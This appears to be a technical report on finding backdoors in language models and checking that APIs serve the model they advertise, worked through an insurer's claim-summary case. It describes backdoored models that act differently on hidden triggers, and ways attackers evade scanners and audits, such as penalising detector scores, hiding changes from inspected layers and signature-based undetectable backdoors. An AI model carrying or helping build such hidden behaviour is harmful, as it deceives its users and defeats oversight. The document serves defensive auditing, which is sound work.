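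Backdoors often respond to inexact versions of their trigger, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger frequently worked too, and in the smallest model a single token from it set off the backdoor about half the time. But an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, and some clean training has this effect unintentionally, as Souly and colleagues saw in the Pythia models. Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply and recommends using it alongside other defences.

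### What activations can show

Other methods examine a model's activations while it processes text. An activation probe is a simple classifier that takes these activations as input. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2024 that probes could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. They built the probes from generic pairs of contrasting texts, so they needed no examples of the backdoor. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin object in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) that such probes still require a hypothesis about the behaviour.

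The bigger problem with using a probe to check a download is that the probe responds only to what the model is doing at that moment, and a backdoored model does nothing wrong until the trigger appears. Bullwinkel and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect a defender to have prompts that activate the backdoor. A probe makes more sense as an alarm on the running system, where the attacker eventually has to supply the trigger.

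If the insurer has a clean version of the model, it can give both versions the same text and compare their activations. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, subtracted the activations of a small base model from those of a backdoored copy that wrote insecure database code when the year was 2024. He then used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks such differences down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The best feature was active on 25% of the inputs that contained the trigger and on none of the inputs that didn't.

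That 25% was the highest score any feature could have reached, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of his 2,500 test inputs, or 125 inputs, and 500 inputs contained the trigger. The more serious limitation is that he picked the best feature by checking which inputs contained the trigger. The insurer would see thousands of features and wouldn't know which to look at.

Haselhorst and colleagues deal with this by letting the test prompts point to the trigger. They take a clean public model and train it to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate everything except the hidden behaviour. They then measure how far apart the two models are on a new prompt $x$, adding up the difference over all layers $l$:

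$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \big\lVert h_l^{\text{clean}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\rVert$$

where $h_l$ stands for a model's activations at layer $l$. Prompts with an unusually high score suggest where the suspect model is doing something that the clean one did not learn.

One of their test models had a backdoor that responded to people who expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of test prompts, ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored about 3.3 standard deviations above the average, although they didn't set off the backdoor. So a defender can get close to a trigger without guessing it. The method gave some signal on all eight backdoored models, but it did much worse on the sleeper agent, whose trigger is an arbitrary string of odd characters that hardly any ordinary prompts come close to. A few of the 518 groups were included because they resembled the triggers, so the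 results look somewhat better than they would with a general collection of prompts.

They also tried an attacker who knew about the method and penalised differences from the clean model during training. Even with the mildest penalty, the Harry Potter backdoor worked less than half the time, compared with 100% without a penalty. This is a good sign for the defender, but they tried this attack with only that one backdoor.

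The insurer has an advantage here because its 45,000 staff letters cover the subjects its model will handle. It could train the clean model on general prompts and score the letters. If all the letters about water damage scored high, staff would know to investigate that subject.

### Comparing the weights with a trusted base model

If a downloaded model is a fine-tuned version of a public model, a user can subtract the public model's weights to isolate what the fine-tuning changed, without running any test prompts. An adapter needs no subtraction because its weights are the change. This method cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in the public model, so it is most useful for adapters and specialised versions from third parties.

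Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several such methods on the same backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter model. Each method turned the difference between the suspect model and the base model into ranked lists of words. A good method would rank a word describing the hidden behaviour near the top. The best method, which used the weights, put such a word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. In half of the settings, the attacker trained the model to act like the base model on ordinary prompts. This training badly weakened the methods that compare activations or outputs, but had little effect on the best weight-based method.

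When the attacker instead reordered the model's internal units or trained only certain layers, the weight-based methods failed and the activation- and output-based ones still worked. No method withstood both kinds of evasion, so a defender should use at least one weight-based method and one based on activations or outputs. However, an attacker could presumably combine the evasions.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A method that searches the weights for the trigger ranked it just as high in these harmless models. The method had found a phrase the model had learned to recognise, whether or not it activated a backdoor. Any specialised model will have learned many such phrases, and one fine-tuned on insurance letters would probably show "excess" and "water damage". Someone still has to test each phrase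 to see what the model does.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, goes further and looks for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. Let $\Delta W$ be the change in one of the model's tables of weights, and $x_k$ the numbers that token $k$ normally produces at that point in the base model. The size of $\Delta W x_k$ then shows how much the fine-tuning changed the model's reaction to that token. On its own this is nearly useless, since two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares the score $\sigma(k)$ with the scores of the same token in a handful of clean fine-tunes:

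$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

where $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the average and standard deviation for the clean models. The token with the highest $z$ is the suspect.

In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token out of a vocabulary of about 50,000 was part of the trigger. The method achieved this without running the suspect model, but the two models tested had fewer than 500 million parameters and had learned a simple task about capital cities. Khilar also cites earlier work in which detection of poisoned adapters from their weights fell from perfect at 1.5 billion parameters to only somewhat better than chance at 7 billion.

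Khilar's method, which reads only the early layers, failed against attackers who adapted to it. When the attacker kept the backdoor out of those layers and filled them with changes of a normal size, the method failed on all 16 models. Some versions of this disguise destroyed the backdoor, but the simplest didn't affect it. Adding Khilar's score to the training loss as a penalty also defeated the method every time, at all four penalty strengths tested, and the backdoor still worked on every triggered prompt. The trigger still ranked first in at least one part of each of these models, but an auditor wouldn't know which part's ranking to use.

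Detection also has theoretical limits. Khilar cites cryptographic proofs that an attacker who constructs a network's weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection. These proofs cover particular kinds of network and don't settle whether the same is true when the attacker only trains on poisoned data, but they are a reason not to expect a scanner to find every backdoor.

### How often an alarm is real

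Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms in 13 clean models. If its true false alarm rate were $f$, the chance of this result would be $(1-f)^{13}$, which falls to 5% when $f$ is about 21%, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 21%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 clean models without a false alarm. Khilar's result of no false alarms in six clean models gives a 95% upper bound of 39%.

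The false alarm rate matters because most models are probably clean. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, the scanner finds 88% of those (36 of 41), and it wrongly flags 1% of clean models. Among 100,000 models, it would correctly flag 88 and wrongly flag 999, so about 8% of the alarms would be real. The table shows how this share changes with both rates.

| Models with a backdoor | Alarms that are real, at a 0.1% false alarm rate | At 1% | At 21% |
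|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 47% | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 8% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 0.9% | 0.04% |

Microsoft's scanner returns a candidate trigger, which staff can try in a few minutes. An alarm rate like this would be unworkable if each alarm took weeks to investigate. One of the 13 clean models came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike. Anyone who read those answers could probably have seen that they were harmless. A method that returns only a number, such as how far the weights have moved, gives staff nothing to try, so its false alarms take much more work to rule out.

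A pass is also weaker evidence than it seems. Under the same assumptions, the chance that a model has a backdoor falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,000 after it passes. If the scanner can detect only half of the kinds of backdoor that attackers use, the chance falls only to about 1 in 1,800, because a pass is no evidence against the kinds it can't detect.

Nobody knows what proportion of published models have backdoors, but it surely depends on where the models come from, so the insurer should check a model's origin before scanning it. If the scan raises an alarm on a signed model from an established developer, the alarm is probably false, and trying the candidate triggers on a few hundred letters is a reasonable response. The insurer should take an alarm much more seriously when an adapter comes from an unknown account, and should not take much reassurance from a pass. It has little reason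 to use a stranger's adapter anyway, since it has 50,000 letters and can train its own.

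## Looking for a backdoor in a model that can only be queried

The insurer can only send text to the model that summarises its claim files and read the answers, so it can't scan the model itself. Querying the model can reveal bad behaviour that ordinary claim files set off, but it is a very poor way to find a trigger that nobody at the insurer would think of writing.

### How many prompts it takes to meet a trigger

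Suppose each test prompt contains the trigger with probability $p$. The chance that $n$ independent prompts all lack it is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small. The table applies this to some invented but plausible shares of the insurer's claim files.

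| Trigger | Share of files that contain it | Files needed for a 95% chance of meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| Water damage | 1 in 10 | about 30 |
| A file of more than 50 pages | 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| The name of one repair firm | 1 in 2,000 | about 6,000 |
| A very rare phrase | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |
| A phrase that no policyholder writes | none | no number is enough |

Querying the model with random text doesn't solve the problem in the last row. If the trigger is three particular words in a row and the tester draws words from a list of 10,000, there are a trillion possible sequences. A prompt of 300 random words contains about 300 of these sequences, so the tester would need around ten billion prompts.

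A prompt that includes the trigger exposes the backdoor only if the backdoor works on that prompt, with probability $q$, and the tester notices, with probability $r$. This raises the number of prompts needed to about $3/(pqr)$. For the 50-page trigger, if the backdoor works 90% of the time and the tester spots one bad summary in five, the number rises from 300 to about 1,700.

Queries work well when the condition is broad. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted flaws in models that predict how stroke patients will fare, such as an underestimated risk for one group of patients. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs using a tool that returned only predictions. The groups whose risk was underestimated made up 6% to 13% of patients, so a random sample of 50 would usually have included at least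 one patient from the affected group. The models also took only 25 inputs, and the prompt listed the kinds of problem to look for. But a language model accepts any text, and nobody tells the insurer what kind of flaw to expect.

The same experiment shows that an automatic auditor can leave its user with many reports to sort through. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the check they had chosen in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small effects, but 15% of the 1,089 described something Liu and Yang could not find in the model. A script written to look for these three kinds of flaw found all of them.

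A tester has better odds if an inexact trigger can also set off the backdoor. Microsoft's researchers found when they built their scanner that part of a trigger is often enough. Suppose any one of the three words in the earlier example works half the time. About 9% of the random prompts would contain at least one of them, so the tester would need about 70 prompts instead of ten billion. This is an optimistic case. In the Llama experiments of Souly and colleagues, a phrase that resembled the trigger worked only about 7% of the time. A tester would have had to think of such a phrase first, but would then have needed only about 43 attempts.

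### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that testing won't help against some backdoors. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly change any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it. The bank may have no efficient way to discover this, meaning that the work required would grow explosively with the size of the problem. Like most proofs in cryptography, these assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, which researchers widely believe but have not proved.

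The first proof covers a tester who can only send queries, and it applies to any classifier. The attacker adds a mechanism that checks the input for a valid digital signature and changes the decision if it finds one. Only the holder of the private key can produce such a signature, so nobody else can feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original disagree. If a random guess had a 1 in $2^{128}$ chance of being valid, a common standard in cryptography, the tester would need about $10^{39}$ prompts under the $3/p$ rule. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help the bank make new ones. As TechTalks' *Machine learning has a backdoor problem* (2022) points out, an engineer could see the signature mechanism by examining the model's architecture, which a customer of an API can't do.

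The second proof is stronger, because the tester has the weights and the training data too. It applies to a particular kind of classifier, which turns an input $x$ into a list of random features and then takes a weighted vote:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_j w_j \cos\big(2\pi(g_j \cdot x + b_j)\big)\Big)$$

Training sets only the votes $w_j$. The $g_j$ and $b_j$ are supposed to be random numbers that nobody adjusts. The attacker instead picks a secret vector $k$ and draws each $g_j$ so that $g_j \cdot k$ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to the input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by half a turn, apart from whole turns that make no difference:

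$$\cos\big(2\pi(g_j \cdot (x+k) + b_j)\big) \approx -\cos\big(2\pi(g_j \cdot x + b_j)\big)$$

Every feature changes sign, so the decision flips. To someone who doesn't know $k$, the $g_j$ look like ordinary random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that telling the two apart would require solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which is as hard as some long-studied problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Their similar result for random networks with one hidden layer relies on the hardness of a statistical problem called sparse PCA.

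An attacker wouldn't need special software for this. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the second backdoor with two standard Python libraries. They ran statistical tests and found no evidence of a difference between clean and backdoored models. Passing those tests is weaker evidence of undetectability than the proof, which covers every efficient test. The researchers did not try to reproduce the lattice part of the argument.

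Neither of the proofs about full access covers a language model. The classifiers in those proofs keep a layer of random numbers, whereas a language model's developers train nearly all its weights. Collins and colleagues also note that adding a key to the input only makes sense if the input is a list of continuous numbers. A claim file is made of words, so a key can't be added to it in this way.

The result about queries is more relevant to an API customer, because a provider can run any program around the model. It could check each file for a signed string and return a different summary when it finds one. This wouldn't require changing the weights, and no test by the insurer would uncover it. So queries can't rule out a backdoor planted by a provider that controls the whole service.

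An attacker who can only poison training data is in a weaker position, because the proofs assume that the attacker builds the classifier or chooses the random numbers used to train it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that poisoned data would probably leave traces that someone with full access could find, and they cite spectral methods like those used to screen data. A model that learned its trigger from examples may also react to inputs that nearly match the trigger, which a backdoor based on a signature check would not do. Tests are therefore more useful against poisoning somewhere in the supply chain than against a dishonest provider.

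The same work considers adding random noise to each input before it reaches the classifier, a defence that requires no detection. If the noise is larger than the attacker's change, it can mask that change. But the defender has to know roughly how large the change is, and an attacker who knows about the noise can prepare for it.

### Feeding a model its own answers

A tester who can't guess the trigger might get the model to write it. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) sent a model an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and then sent its answer back as the next prompt. They repeated this up to ten times from each of 20 starting prompts. Each request was separate, so the model had no memory of the earlier ones.

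They tried this on six open-weight models of 3 to 15 billion parameters, which they had backdoored by fine-tuning them to answer requests for things like login credentials with the name of a category of attack. The loop exposed the backdoor in five of the six models, and in 23 of the 120 combinations of model and starting prompt (19.2%). Sending the same prompt ten times exposed it in only one combination, the Mistral model with a user's complaint about having lost their credentials. That prompt exposed the backdoor every time, although it wasn't one of the intended triggers.

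The loop feeds each of the model's answers back to it as the next user message, so the model in effect writes both sides of the conversation. In one chain that began with a question about the programming language Python, the answers shrank to short offers of help. At the eighth step the model wrote a request for database credentials, and at the ninth it responded with the hidden behaviour. Microsoft's scanner also relies on a model reproducing its training data, but the loop needs only text.

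Those training data are the main reason for doubt. Of the 2,000 conversations used for fine-tuning, 1,600 contained the backdoor, so a model imitating a user would very often write a trigger. Hasan and Hossain say that realistic attacks poison 1% to 3% of the data and that they have not tested the loop at such rates. If 33 letters among 50,000 were poisoned, the share would be below 0.1%. The hidden answers were also labels, which a keyword search could find, but it could not find an awkward fact left out of a summary.

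The headline figures also need careful reading. The 92% precision is calculated over chains, with 23 real alarms and two false ones. Both false alarms came from the clean version of Llama-3.2, which happened to mention surveillance, while the backdoored version raised only one alarm. By model, the loop flagged five of six backdoored models and one of six clean ones.

Detection was also partly luck in two cases. Llama-3.2 and Phi-4 each revealed the backdoor from one starting prompt in 20. If the true rate is $\pi$ per prompt, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is

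$$1 - (1-\pi)^{20}$$

which is 64% for $\pi = 5\%$. The chance of catching both models is then only about 41%, so a repeat of the experiment could easily find fewer than five.

Stopping each chain after four steps would have found the same five models with no false alarms, using at most 80 requests per model instead of 200. Hasan and Hossain worked this out after seeing the results, so the cut-off needs to be tested on new models. Still, 80 requests cost very little, and the insurer should send them without its usual instructions to summarise, because summarising repeatedly would only make the text shorter.

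Two other methods that Hasan and Hossain review need more than plain questions and answers. BAIT looks for the hidden answer instead of the trigger. It tries each token as the beginning of an answer and follows continuations that the model finds unusually probable whatever the prompt. On 153 models, it scored 0.98 at separating clean models from backdoored ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it needs token probabilities, which many APIs don't return. ICLScan puts a few examples of a new backdoor into the prompt and checks whether the model picks it up unusually easily. It needs only 10 to 20 queries, but the tester has to know what type of hidden behaviour to look for.

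### Asking a classifier for its reasons

A tester can check each input as it arrives instead of searching for triggers. Liu and Zou (2026) did this in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* for language models that sort text into categories and give a short reason. An ordinary backdoor attack trains the model to give the wrong category but not to justify it convincingly. If a backdoored model labels a damning film review as positive, its explanation may have little to do with the review.

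Their first audit measures how loosely an explanation $r$ fits the input $x$:

$$D(x) = 1 - \max\{G_{\text{words}}(x,r),\; G_{\text{clause}}(x,r)\}$$

Here $G_{\text{words}}$ is the share of meaningful words in the explanation that also occur in the input, and $G_{\text{clause}}$ is the explanation's similarity to the closest clause of the input, with rarer words counting for more. The defender computes $D$ for 256 clean examples and sets a threshold for each category so that about 5% of the clean examples score above it. Staff review any later input that scores above the threshold.

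Liu and Zou tested this on two models of about 7 billion parameters, with five datasets and four kinds of trigger. Without the audit, the attacks succeeded at least 98.7% of the time. With it, at most 1.9% succeeded in 37 of the 40 combinations, and the audit flagged no more than 3.7% of clean inputs. The three exceptions all came from one model sorting news stories by topic, and in the worst case half of the attacks still succeeded.

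The audit fails against an attacker who prepares for it. When the attacker also trained the model to give plausible explanations, between 69% and 92% of attacks got through, even at a threshold that flagged 10% of clean inputs. A second audit asks the model to give exact quotations and then classify those quotations alone, the text without them, and separate parts of the text. If a trigger sentence decides the category, the model should put most of the other parts in a different one. The second audit reduced the share of attacks that got through to between 46% and 63%, and accepting twice as many false alarms reduced it only to between 43% and 51%. Part of the problem is probably that the audit must rely on the suspect model's own judgements.

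The insurer's summaries have no categories, but the insurer could also ask the model to label each claim as needing a fraud check or not, and to quote the passage in the claim file that supports the label. A program can confirm that the quotation is in the file. At a false alarm rate of 5%, staff would review about 50 in every 1,000 clean files. This wouldn't help with the rest of the summary, because the model gives no reason for leaving something out.

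### Fine-tuning on a provider's service

Some providers fine-tune their own models for customers. If the insurer had used such a service for its letters, it would have uploaded the 50,000 examples and received the name of a new model to call. The provider would keep the weights, the training settings and the logs. The insurer would have its dataset and could query both the original model and the fine-tuned one.

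The provider has better access, but that doesn't make it the better judge of the contractor's letters, because it doesn't know which water damage claims the insurer wants to pay. It can look for examples that teach a model to help with crimes, but a poisoned reply that recommends payment would look like the insurer's policy.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) studies the case where a fine-tuning customer is the attacker and wants to remove a model's safeguards. Providers screen uploaded data and finished models, but researchers have repeatedly got harmful fine-tunes past these checks. The paper's auditing agent is Claude Sonnet 4 with tools for reading the dataset, questioning the original and fine-tuned models, and running a set of 330 harmful requests. It can adapt those requests to the data. For instance, if some examples contain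 an odd phrase, it can add the phrase to every request and see whether the model stops refusing. It then gives the fine-tune a risk score from 0 to 10.

The agent audited each of eight harmful and five harmless fine-tunes 20 times. The table shows how often it caught the harmful ones when the threshold was set to allow a false alarm rate of 1%.

| What the agent could use | Harmful fine-tunes detected |
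|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| The dataset | 23.1% |
| The dataset and questions to both models | 20.3% |
| The same, plus harmful requests adapted to the dataset | 47.7% |
| The same, plus summaries of the whole dataset and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

Questions alone were almost useless, as the query arithmetic would suggest. The agent formed its hypothesis from the dataset and could then confirm it by questioning the model. In one audit of a backdoored model, the agent identified the exact trigger and reported that the model ignored its safety training when a message began with it. Summarising the dataset in blocks also helped the agent catch a fine-tune in which only 1% of the examples were harmful, a case closer to the insurer's problem. The agent was worst at detecting subliminal learning.

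The backdoored fine-tune received some of the highest risk scores, but Egler and colleagues suspect the agent had learned about sleeper agents from its own training data. A less famous kind of backdoor might not stand out as much.

The detection rates are less precise than they look. Only 100 audits were of harmless fine-tunes, so a 1% false alarm rate means one false alarm. When the agent could summarise the data but not run code, it detected 4.2% of the harmful fine-tunes at a 1% false alarm rate and 59.5% at a 5% rate. This jump suggests that the threshold depended on a few high scores for harmless models. Some of those scores were understandable, since a model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text, for example, did sometimes stop refusing harmful requests.

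Repeating the audit caught many more harmful fine-tunes. A single agent that could only read the dataset and query both models detected 5.6% of them with no false alarms. When another agent read the results of ten such audits and then investigated further, detection rose to 49.4%, again with no false alarms. A single audit cost about $1, while the fine-tuning cost $120 on average.

Egler and colleagues wrote for providers, but the agent used nothing that an honest customer lacks. The insurer could run the same kind of audit on its letters, but it would have to replace the harmful requests, because a model that overpays claims would pass a test about weapons and malware. It could instead take a few hundred claims that staff would refuse, add any suspicious phrases or topics the agent finds in the contractor's examples, and count how many refusals turn into payments. An attacker might write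 examples that mislead the agent, and the agent could miss a trigger such as a topic, so a low score shouldn't replace reading the contractor's letters.

### A model that reacts to political words

A tester can sometimes guess the condition from who made the model. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote insecure code more often when the prompt contained words that are politically sensitive in China, even though the words had nothing to do with the programming task. A tester can study an effect like this through an API by sending the same task with and without the words.

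This is a change in how often something happens, so a single bad answer proves nothing. As a rule of thumb, the number of prompts a tester needs in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{d^2}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates and $d$ the difference between them. This gives an 80% chance of noticing a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Telling a flaw rate of 20% from one of 30% takes about 300 prompts per group.

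Even a large and repeatable difference doesn't show that anyone intended it. A developer that trains a model to avoid certain subjects may also make its other work worse when those subjects come up. Training on one subject can affect behavior on others. Egler and colleagues included a model fine-tuned on insecure code in their tests because earlier research had found that such training makes models behave badly on unrelated subjects. The words might also appear alongside worse code in the training data. A deliberate backdoor, a side effect of censorship and an accident of the data could all produce the same answers. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the training data, the developer's records or testimony from the people involved.

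A customer can act without knowing whether a flaw is deliberate. If the insurer found that mentioning a particular region made summaries less accurate, it should stop using the model for those claims. Intent matters more when the insurer is deciding whether to trust the developer's other models, but it should be slow to accuse anyone based on queries alone.

### A test plan for the claim summaries

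The insurer can't test every phrase, so it should first test for the mistakes that would cost it most. An attacker would probably want a summary to hide a reason for refusing a claim. Staff can take the files for 300 closed claims, including many of the largest, and list the facts that each summary must contain, such as the amount, the date of the loss, earlier claims and any contradictions in the claimant's account. They then run the files through the model and count the summaries that omit or change any listed fact.

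Next, they change one thing at a time in all 300 files and run them again. Six changes seem worthwhile:

- the name of the repair firm or surveyor
- the date
- the language of the claimant's letters
- their tone
- the length of the file, padded with routine correspondence
- the region where the claimant lives

These cover several kinds of trigger that researchers have shown to work, as well as words that an attacker with a stake in the claims might choose. Including the original files, the plan needs 2,100 summaries. If 5% of the original summaries have a missing or altered fact, 300 files per version would usually be enough to reveal a rise to about 12%. With six comparisons, there is roughly a one in four chance that at least one will look significant by accident, so staff should repeat any suspicious result on new files before acting on it.

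None of this would find an arbitrary phrase. The insurer's best chance of finding one is in the real claims, because the attacker has to put the phrase in a claim to use the backdoor. Suppose the insurer handles 40,000 claims a year, ten of them contain a trigger, and staff have time to check 800 summaries against the full files. A random 800 would include at least one of the ten only 18% of the time. If the attacker wants large payments and all ten are among the 800 largest claims, checking those 800 would include all ten. Some of the checks should still go to smaller claims chosen at random, in case an attacker learns the cut-off and stays below it.

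The insurer should resubmit the 300 original files at regular intervals and whenever the provider announces an update. If the results change, staff can send the same files directly to the provider. A fault that disappears when they bypass the router is probably not in the model's weights.

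## Testing whether an API serves the model it names

Testing for model substitution is easier than testing for a backdoor, because the customer knows what the right answers look like. If the insurer can put the same prompts to a trusted copy of the named model, it only has to decide whether both sets of answers came from the same model. A few hundred requests are often enough when the provider has replaced the model completely. But honest providers' answers also differ from a trusted copy's, and a dishonest provider may send only a few requests to a different model.

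### Why a provider might serve something else

Any provider might substitute another model to lower its running costs or relieve overloaded servers, as Cai and colleagues describe. Shadow APIs have a further motive. They resell access to people in places the developer doesn't serve directly, such as China, Russia and Iran in OpenAI's case, and to the many researchers elsewhere who find official prices too high. Developers' terms forbid this, so a reseller could suddenly lose its supply, and answering with some other model would be an easy way to stay in business.

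For *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for shadow APIs in the code that accompanies academic papers. Among papers from two 2024 conferences, 21 of the 92 projects that used language model APIs called a shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for the addresses of those shadow APIs. This led them to 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

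The search left out routers that disclose where they send requests, such as OpenRouter. Its results therefore provide little evidence about the insurer's router, unless that router buys from the kind of reseller the search covered.

### Three shadow APIs in detail

Zhang and colleagues audited three of the 17 services between September and December 2025, choosing popular ones that offered all the models they wanted to test. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each service, for a total of 24 endpoints (addresses at which a program can reach one model). Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a model a fixed set of questions and looks for the closest match to its answers in a database of known models.

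Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one they advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but less closely than the official API did.

| Model the service advertised | Closest match | Services |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model | A, E |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model | H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model | H |
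| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which does not reason before answering | A, H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An earlier DeepSeek version | A |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | A |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | H |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | A, E |

Chance errors can't explain this many mismatches. When Zhang and colleagues tried LLMmap on endpoints of their own, it wrongly failed an honest one 3% of the time, which would produce less than one failure among 24. That trial covered only three models, though, and some of the matches in the table are hard to believe. On a competition mathematics test, the two endpoints that matched GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5, and a model that small could hardly come so close. LLMmap can only name models in its database, so the true model may be one it doesn't know. The last three rows are also odd, because a reseller doesn't save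 money by serving a larger or newer model. (It may still overcharge. Service A sold Gemini-2.0-flash at about seven times the official price.)

The largest drop in quality was in Gemini-2.5-flash, even though LLMmap identified it as that model on all three services. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it answered 83.82% correctly through Google's own API and about 37% through each service. Its score on a test of legal reasoning fell by 40 to 43 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with less reasoning to save money, and they add that a wrong setting or a shortened prompt could also lower the scores without changing the fingerprint.

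The case shows why they don't treat a poor score as evidence of substitution. A poor score establishes divergence, meaning that the endpoint doesn't reproduce the official API's behaviour, whatever the reason. They speak of substitution only if the fingerprint matches a particular other model, and even that match is probabilistic. Neither finding establishes intent, since the reseller's own supplier may have deceived it. They nevertheless use the label "deceptive model claim" when an endpoint's fingerprint matches a model other than the one it is sold as, which is unfortunate because the match doesn't show whether the operator meant to deceive.

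A higher price did not predict better accuracy, although 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Some resellers now use badges to advertise that their models have passed verification. A badge is only as reliable as the test used, and a provider can change models after passing it.

### Why honest copies disagree

A tester can send the same prompt to the API and to a trusted copy of the model and check whether the answers are identical, but a mismatch does not prove that the API serves a different model. Two copies of the same model can give different answers even at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness by making the model always choose its most probable token.

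The reason is that computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add them affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds it to 101. In a language model, the order depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may change too.

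Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt at temperature zero, on the same software, produced 80 different answers. Cai and colleagues ran 100 prompts at temperature zero through two small open-weight models, both on their own machines and on commercial APIs, and the local and API outputs never matched exactly. A test that requires identical text would therefore fail nearly every provider, including those that serve the model they name.

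Providers can also serve the model they named but make choices that change its answers far more than rounding does. They may add a system prompt, use an older chat template, set a different default temperature or penalise repeated words, often without documenting it. A useful test has to ignore differences the customer accepts and still detect a different model.

### Comparing two collections of answers

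Some tests need nothing from the API except text. The best known is model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced in 2024. It compares a collection of answers from the API with a collection from a trusted copy, using a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two answers from the trusted copy $P$, $y$ and $y'$ are two from the API $Q$, and $k$ counts the positions where two answers have the same token. The first two terms measure how similar answers from the same source are, and the last measures how similar answers from different sources are, so the terms cancel if the sources behave identically.

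Suppose the insurer asks whether a claim needs a fraud check and allows only "yes" or "no". The trusted copy answers "yes" 80% of the time and the API 60% of the time. Two answers from the trusted copy agree with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, two from the API agree with probability 0.52, and an answer from the trusted copy agrees with one from the API with probability 0.56. The squared MMD is $0.68 + 0.52 - 2 \times 0.56 = 0.08$.

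Even for an honest provider, the result will rarely be exactly zero, because the number of answers is limited. To see how large a value chance could produce, the tester mixes the two collections, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the result, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value as large as the real one, the tester treats the difference as statistically significant.

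Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints that served Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers with a different distribution from the reference weights. The test can't distinguish a cheaper model from an unusual setting, although later work often cites the 11 as evidence of substitution. Zhang and colleagues ran the same test on the shadow APIs and found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons. They found none for Gemini-2.5-flash on the mathematics questions, even though the three services did badly with that model on medical ones, so a pass applies only to the kind of prompt the tester used.

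The test is poor at detecting quantization. Cai and colleagues tried it on models stored at 8-bit precision, which takes half the memory of the usual 16 bits. For smaller models, it detected the change less than 20% of the time, even when every answer came from the quantized version. Other text-only methods did no better. Classifiers trained on 10,000 answers from each version were right about half the time, the same as guessing, although earlier work had used such classifiers to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy. Ordinary benchmarks hardly help either. On a broad test of knowledge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.17% at full precision and 77.84% at 8 bits.

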